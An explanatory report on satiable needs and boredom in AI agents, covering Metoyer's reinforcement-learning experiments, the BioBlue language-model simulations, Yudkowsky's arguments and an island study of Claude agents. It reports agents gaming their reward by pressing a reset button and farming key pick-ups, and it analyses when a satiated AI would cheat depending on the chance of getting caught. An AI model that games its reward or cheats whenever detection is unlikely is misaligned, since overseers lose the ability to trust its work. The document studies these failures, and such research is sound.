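The agents with the reset kept their needs low. On 200 test layouts of DoorKey, their drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum relief. In training, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit.

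The agents pressed the reset less single-mindedly than an addict would, though their behaviour looks like addiction. An agent acting at random would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% or 19% when needs grew quickly. Their behaviour was otherwise close to random, with an entropy of 1.84 to 1.94 out of a possible 1.95. They had learned to press the reset more often when their needs grew faster, but they had not learned the task.

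### Why the best policy still solves the task

An episode that ends in failure earns no task reward, so its total is at most 0.75 however often the agent presses the reset. Suppose instead that the agent presses it once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, which is the median length of the shortest solution in DoorKey. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, each is at most 17/160 ≈ 0.106 at the end. The final drive is then at most 3 × 0.106² ≈ 0.034, and the total reward is at least

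0.75 − 0.034 + (1 − 0.9 × 18/640) ≈ 1.69.

With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is still about 1.54, twice the most that a failed episode can earn.

Metoyer calculated the returns of actual solutions on 200 layouts of each task. In every setting with a reset, the best solution that used it once or twice had a discounted return of at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The comparison was closer in DoorKey without the reset when needs grew by 1/20 per step. There, the shortest route earned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, but a route that included dropping the key once and picking it up again always earned more.

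Under this reward, solving the task was therefore the best plan on every layout tested, but the learning algorithm failed to find it. Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments, assuming that the agent could see the whole layout. The agents in the experiments had a limited view, but that cannot fully explain the failure, since agents without the reset had the same view and usually succeeded.

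The reset may make random behaviour too rewarding, though Metoyer did not test this explanation. A random agent presses it about 91 times in 640 steps, so it should collect most of the available relief without learning anything. Each press also earns an immediate reward, while the agent rarely reaches the goal, so relief may make it harder to learn from the goal reward. All but one of the 80 DoorKey training runs with the reset reached the goal at least once, typically early on. But of the 77 that reached it and ended in failure, only 7 showed signs of having partly learned the task first.

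The needs helped when the agent could not tamper with them. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 training runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the reward each time the agent pressed the reset:

| Cost per press | Successful training runs | Share of steps spent pressing |
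|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to fully restore performance on the task, though the agents learned it more slowly than they did without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 training runs would succeed with this penalty.

In a smaller, simplified version of DoorKey, the reset was worth only 0.012 to the best policy, because picking up the key and opening the door would soon relieve the same needs. The best policy stopped using the reset once the penalty for it exceeded 0.0114. The PPO agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values in between.

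### Picking up the key again and again

Agents can also exploit satiable needs without a reset. In DoorKey, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the need to pick things up, which Metoyer calls farming. With normalisation on, farming was more common when needs grew faster. Out of 20 training runs at each growth rate, it occurred in none at 1/160 per step, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

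Farming was a bad plan even by the agent's own reward. While the agent played with the key, its other two needs rose almost to their maximum of 1. If both reach 1, drive is at least 2, so the relief for the episode is at most 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. Agents whose needs grew by 1/20 per step received totals between −1.54 and −1.27.

Farming did not occur with normalisation off, and it did not last in KeyCorridor. When needs grew by 1/20 per step there, the agents at first picked up the key about 28 times per episode, but later stopped farming and solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 training runs in this setting would end in farming, but none did.

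A control experiment replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event, including repeats. Even with normalisation off, all 20 training runs ended in farming, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points of bonus per episode. The task gives at most 1 point, so farming gives more reward than finishing. The bound on relief removes that incentive, though some agents with bounded needs still farmed. Another control gave each bonus only once per episode, and all 20 training runs learned the task.

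### What else the predictions got wrong

Metoyer wrote down hypotheses before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One was a formula for predicting farming from the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the size of the bonus. It implied that reducing γ to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers in 10 training runs, but there were 7. Another was that agents start farming because they discover it before the goal. If so, placing them near the goal early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.

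Metoyer also expected agents to learn faster if their needs grew back, but agents with a growth rate of 1/160 first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs didn't grow back. The needs seem to have helped because they rewarded the agent for getting the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal. Agents with only the need to explore solved DoorKey in 11 or 0 of 20 training runs, depending on the growth rate, while agents with an ordinary novelty bonus solved it in 17.

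The experiments covered two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO. Metoyer varied only PPO's normalisation and, in one set of runs, γ. One of the settings left fixed controls how strongly PPO encourages random actions, which could matter because the failed agents' behaviour stayed so close to random.

### Language models that don't stop at enough

Metoyer's agents had to learn everything from reward, whereas a language model can be told that a need has a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested whether language models act on such information over many steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played four simple text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps per simulation. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

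| Simulation | What the model should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily and keep the stock high | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One need | Keep it near its target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two independent needs | Keep both near their targets | Both models tended to push one far above its target |
| Two goods with diminishing returns | Keep the totals balanced | Both models tended to collect only one |

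In the simulation with one need, the level H changes according to

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + Δₜ,

where a is the amount the model consumes and Δ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. The model earns a for consuming, but if the level is more than 10 away from its target, it also receives a penalty of ten times the distance. The version with two needs works in much the same way, with separate rewards for each.

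In one run of the two-need simulation, GPT-4o mini handled both needs sensibly at first. It then consumed more and more of the second good, and by step 99 it was adding 325 units to a need already more than 10,600 above its target. For that step it received a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of more than 100,000. It should have consumed none and waited for the level to fall.

The simulation with diminishing returns starts with totals of 110 and 120 for two goods, and the model can add up to 10 units per step. The reward for each good is the increase in the logarithm of its total, to base 1.01, and imbalance between the goods is penalized. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began putting all 10 units into the first good at every step, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned 0.9 but would have earned 6.3 in the second good. The imbalance penalty on that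 step was 460.

The resource simulation produced a different kind of repetition. The stock S becomes

(S − h + 1)^1.1

after a harvest of h, up to a limit of 20. With a stock of 20, the model can therefore take 5 units at every step without reducing it. GPT-4o mini instead ended one run by cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, an average of 3 per step.

These failures differ from ordinary reward hacking because they reduce the models' reward. They also differ from Metoyer's result because the models only read these rewards as text and were never trained on them. The simulations therefore test whether a model keeps following a satiable goal, but not what it would learn from being trained on one.

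The failures often began after many correct steps, well before the model's context was full, and Pihlakas and colleagues report that the models usually did not recover. When the two goods had diminishing returns, an explicit hint to balance them helped considerably, but some runs still failed. The models may fail because they continue the pattern of their recent answers, so a few large numbers in a row make another more likely. They may also fall back on maximising when uncertain, or their training may have added up different objectives in a way that made it acceptable to neglect one. The later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the first explanation but leaves open why models would continue the pattern only when they have several objectives.

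Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for patterns in individual runs and did not report overall failure rates, so it is unclear how often these failures occur. Both models are small and far behind the leading models of late 2026, which makes the results weak evidence about current systems. The tests would be easy to repeat because the programs are public and only about 250 to 300 lines each.

### Small gains and free actions

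Bounding an agent's reward does not limit what it will do for a small gain. In the simplified version of DoorKey, the reset was worth only 0.012, but the best policy still used it because it lost nothing by doing so. Likewise, an agent that needs exactly 100 paperclips could keep guarding and recounting them to raise its confidence that it has 100 from 99.9% to 99.99%.

At some point, guarding the paperclips would conflict too much with the agent's other needs, such as saving energy. But the agent might then hand the job to a program without those needs, which could guard the paperclips relentlessly with almost no effort from the agent. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the agent needs that the program's side effects would disturb.

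When reward is bounded, a small penalty can be enough to deter an agent that plans well. Under Redwood Research's proposal, a satiated AI receives a reward of 0.99 for cooperating. If undetected cheating gives it 1 and getting caught gives it 0, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 1%. Without the guaranteed reward, an AI that expected only 0.2 from honest work would cheat unless the chance of getting caught was at least 80%.

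This calculation assumes that the AI has no larger ambitions and responds correctly to small differences in reward. Metoyer's agents did not respond correctly to reward, since they failed even when solving the task would have earned them twice as much. A developer therefore cannot work out how large a penalty a trained agent needs from the reward alone, and has to test penalties on the agent itself.

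## Whether a capable agent would seek variety untaught

Metoyer's agents could tire of things only because Metoyer had given them needs to satisfy. Designers could skip this work if every sufficiently capable agent came to dislike repetition without being designed to. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this would not happen.

### Boredom as a particular human value

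Yudkowsky listed boredom, sympathy and consciousness as three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. By boredom he meant a dislike of activities that no longer teach anything, except breathing, which is too simple to vary, and thinking, which covers an immense range of different thoughts. He thought people should seek novelty between these extremes, and that changing the colour of a few pixels in a familiar video game level would not count.

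He expected readers to object that every rational agent must balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (using the best option found so far), so every such agent will sometimes get bored and explore. He replied that a paperclip maximiser would at first devote many resources to finding better ways to make paperclips. As the search produced fewer improvements, the maximiser would shift its resources to production and repeat the best known method indefinitely.

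Yudkowsky argued that humans differ because evolution turned exploration from a useful strategy into a desire. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people now want novelty even when it does neither, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. He imagined aliens without this desire, who might replay the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found while unconscious AIs searched for a better one. Their own lives would contain no variety, even though their civilisation would still explore.

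In a second essay that year, he argued that human value is fragile because losing a single part of it, such as boredom, could make the future almost worthless.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the argument in a shorter form. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* considers an AI that wants to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. According to the supplement, such an AI would not experience boredom by default, and if it did, it would be bored by different things than humans are. Fun plays no part in how the AI chooses its actions, so making cubes is not a mistaken attempt to have fun. The claim is only about the default, so it doesn't rule out developers training a human kind of boredom into an AI, intentionally or not.

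### A bandit in which exploration stops

A two-armed bandit problem shows why an ideal learner can end up repeating one choice. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 is either 80% or 20%. At first the agent considers these two chances equally likely.

Each success with B quadruples the odds that B is the good arm, and each failure divides them by 4. With γ = 0.9, continuing with B is worthwhile only while the odds are above about 0.19. The odds are 0.25 when B has had one more failure than successes, and 0.06 when it has had two more. The best plan is therefore to pull B until it has had two more failures than successes, and then pull A forever. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so the agent never has a reason to go back.

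If B is the poor arm, the agent abandons it after 3.3 pulls on average. If B is the good arm, the agent stays with it forever in 15 cases out of 16, and in the other case an unlucky start makes the agent abandon it permanently. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, leaves B only after seeing three more failures than successes. It abandons a good B in just 1 case out of 64, but it also ends up pulling one arm forever.

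Suppose that pulling the same arm twice in a row pays 0.4 less the second time, because whoever receives the payoffs gets tired of it. Once the agent knows that B pays 0.8 on average, repeating B earns 0.4 per pull, while alternating between the arms earns 0.65. The agent should keep alternating even though it has nothing left to learn.

The disagreement about boredom depends on whether variety is a means to learning or something valued for itself, because only in the second case does it continue after learning ends.

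In a changing world, an agent may never finish learning, because a neglected option B may have improved, as in the model of Agrawal and colleagues. But the agent checks B only as often as the rate of change justifies. If B has a 1% chance at each step of drawing a new payout rate at random, the agent waits dozens of steps before checking, which is far too long for a listener who wants folk after every jazz track.

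### Agents that never tire of a failing approach

The opposing view is that boredom is useful to almost any agent with difficult goals. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* calls it a poor example of a basic human value because it is "instrumental to other values". The post also suggests that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, because human values probably overlap. Losing one may therefore do limited damage, much as a trained neural network can still perform well after losing some of its neurons.

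In the discussion under *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, the post's writer said that boredom leads people to find useful things to do, and that an AI that never got bored but otherwise resembled a human would be bad at open-ended tasks and so unlikely to take over. A reader replied that a drive can be useful without being learned for its usefulness, and offered fear of heights as a clearer example. This fear helps people stay alive, but they are born with it and don't need to work out that falls are dangerous. The reader also disagreed about AI, arguing that a designer who wanted to make a humanlike AI as capable as possible would build in boredom for its "childhood" and then let the boredom fade to zero, because the AI would learn better ways of deciding when to move on.

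The language models in *BioBlue* drifted into repeating harmful actions although they could read the penalties, and an agent with that tendency would do badly on any long project. But good statistical reasoning can make an agent change approach without boredom, so boredom is most useful to agents that reason less well. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that an approach can work at all, and that a workable approach succeeds on 10% of attempts. After one failure its estimate falls to 47%, and after twenty it falls to 11%. If switching carries no penalty and the agent has untried approaches that it rates at 50%, it should switch after the first failure.

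*Against Against Boredom* describes boredom as a push out of a local maximum, a position better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. An agent rewarded only for improvement receives zero reward there. The designer could make standing still unpleasant by adding a negative constant to the reward. Over an endless run, a constant adds the same amount to the return of every plan, so it cannot make a varied plan the best one. The negative constant can still help an agent learn by making untried options look better than familiar ones, as the aspiration level did for the agents of Dubey and colleagues.

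The post compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a local maximum. The probability of accepting a loss of d is exp(−d/T), where T is the temperature. A loss of 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 0.7% chance at T = 0.2. The usual procedure lowers T towards zero, so the search accepts worse positions less and less often and finally settles. This fits the proposal for a boredom that fades after childhood better than it fits a lasting taste for variety.

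One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that competition would preserve boredom, citing animals as evidence. Parrots, dogs and humans get bored, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to live longer and face more varied conditions, so they have to learn. The critic concluded that if AIs have to compete in a changing world, the successful ones will get bored too. The evidence is weak, since the critic judged which animals tolerate boredom mainly by how little they move. The argument also supports variety only as a means to an end. It doesn't apply to a single AI without competitors, the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

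### What counts as doing the same thing

The economist Robin Hanson, on whose blog the boredom essay appeared, doubted that humans value novelty in Yudkowsky's sense. He thought many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they do want something new, such as another car, they want it for status and don't expect to learn from it. Other readers replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, because the same people vary their meals and films and would hate to repeat one game level forever.

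People who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times may enjoy repetition, or they may notice small differences that a newcomer would miss. Playing against friends also makes each race less predictable. Whether an agent is repeating itself depends on how finely one describes its behavior, just as whether a reward is Markov depends on how the designer describes the state.

Another reader pointed out that strawberries can be enjoyable again after six months. The eater learns nothing new from them, so this is satiation followed by recovery. Yudkowsky's definition of boredom does not cover this case because it ties boredom to learning. A designer who gave an AI the boredom he describes would still have to model appetite separately.

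### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT reported what a capable agent does when nobody gives it a task. They put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The model read the positions and shapes of these objects as text, and could walk, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours alone on their own copy of the island. Every hour, the program cleared each agent's context and put the objects back, but the agents kept their notes.

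The agents built towers, climbed hills, ran experiments and invented games. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another agent put eight cubes around a monument and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. A third celebrated 50 cycles of juggling, then cancelled the record when it noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, too fast for real catches.

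All the agents started under the same conditions but developed differently. Eight reached the Spire, the island's highest point, between hours 2 and 30. Agent 12 never stood on any raised platform, because it had noted early on that jumping was useless for climbing. It spent most of its time arranging the cubes into pictures, making a different one in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island:

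| Result | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from low ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The model's weights did not change during the experiment, so any improvement had to come from the notes. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on making extra cubes by throwing the rock hard, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent had written harmful advice to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them, and it built taller ones after the researchers removed this advice. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump. The researchers had not known about this rule, which an AI coding assistant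 had added while writing the simulator.

The agents evidently learned useful things while nobody was directing them. It is less clear whether variety was responsible, because the study had no group that spent 30 hours practising one activity or following instructions. It compared the agents with ones that had no experience, which are easy to outperform.

### Prompts, resets and human text

The agents received some prompting. A file describing their character included the sentence "You get bored easily" and a statement that they loved exploring. Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received an automatic message to continue "doing whatever you want to do".

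Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without the character file and with a much shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in their range of activities. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full description but did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. Telling a model that it gets bored easily was therefore neither necessary for variety nor enough to produce it.

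Greater capability doesn't fully explain the variety either. Within the Claude family, another Claude model rated the agents on four signs of play, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each. But agents running GPT-5.5, which came out in the same year as Opus 4.7, spent much of their time resting or organising their files. The GPT-5.5 agents ran in a different coding program, which may explain part of the difference between them and the Opus agents.

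The hourly resets probably mattered more than the wording of the prompts. Cloos and colleagues report that agents without resets became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, so they added the resets. Even then, some agents spent long periods doing nothing, although Leong (2026), in *Researchers Leave AI Stranded On A Virtual Island With Strange Results*, reported that the agent did not sit idle or break down into repetitive loops. An agent with a strong taste for variety of its own should not need hourly resets to stay active.

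The notes also helped by giving the agents a record of what they had already done. At the start of a session, agent 12 would read its list of earlier pictures and choose a subject that was missing. Agent 9 made a new pattern every hour from hour 15 to the end, including a sundial, an octagon and several constellations. The patterns were all different, but agent 9 spent those fifteen hours arranging the same cubes on the ground, so Yudkowsky might consider the variety superficial.

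The largest unknown is the influence of human writing. Bowling, basketball, constellations and memorials are all human inventions, and the model had read about them in training. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This is a good argument about their skills, but a model could still have picked up a preference for variety from human text and applied it in an unfamiliar place. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* includes a remark by its author, in the comments, that language models largely approximate human agency.

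If the model's taste for variety came from human writing, the result is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because the developers put human boredom into the model by training it on that writing. The CoastRunners boat-racing agent, which learned from points instead of text, circled the same three targets indefinitely.

The study also could not show whether the agents would still seek variety once they had nothing left to learn, because one of them first reached the Spire in its final hour. To find out, researchers could run agents without resets in a world small enough to learn completely and watch what they do afterwards.
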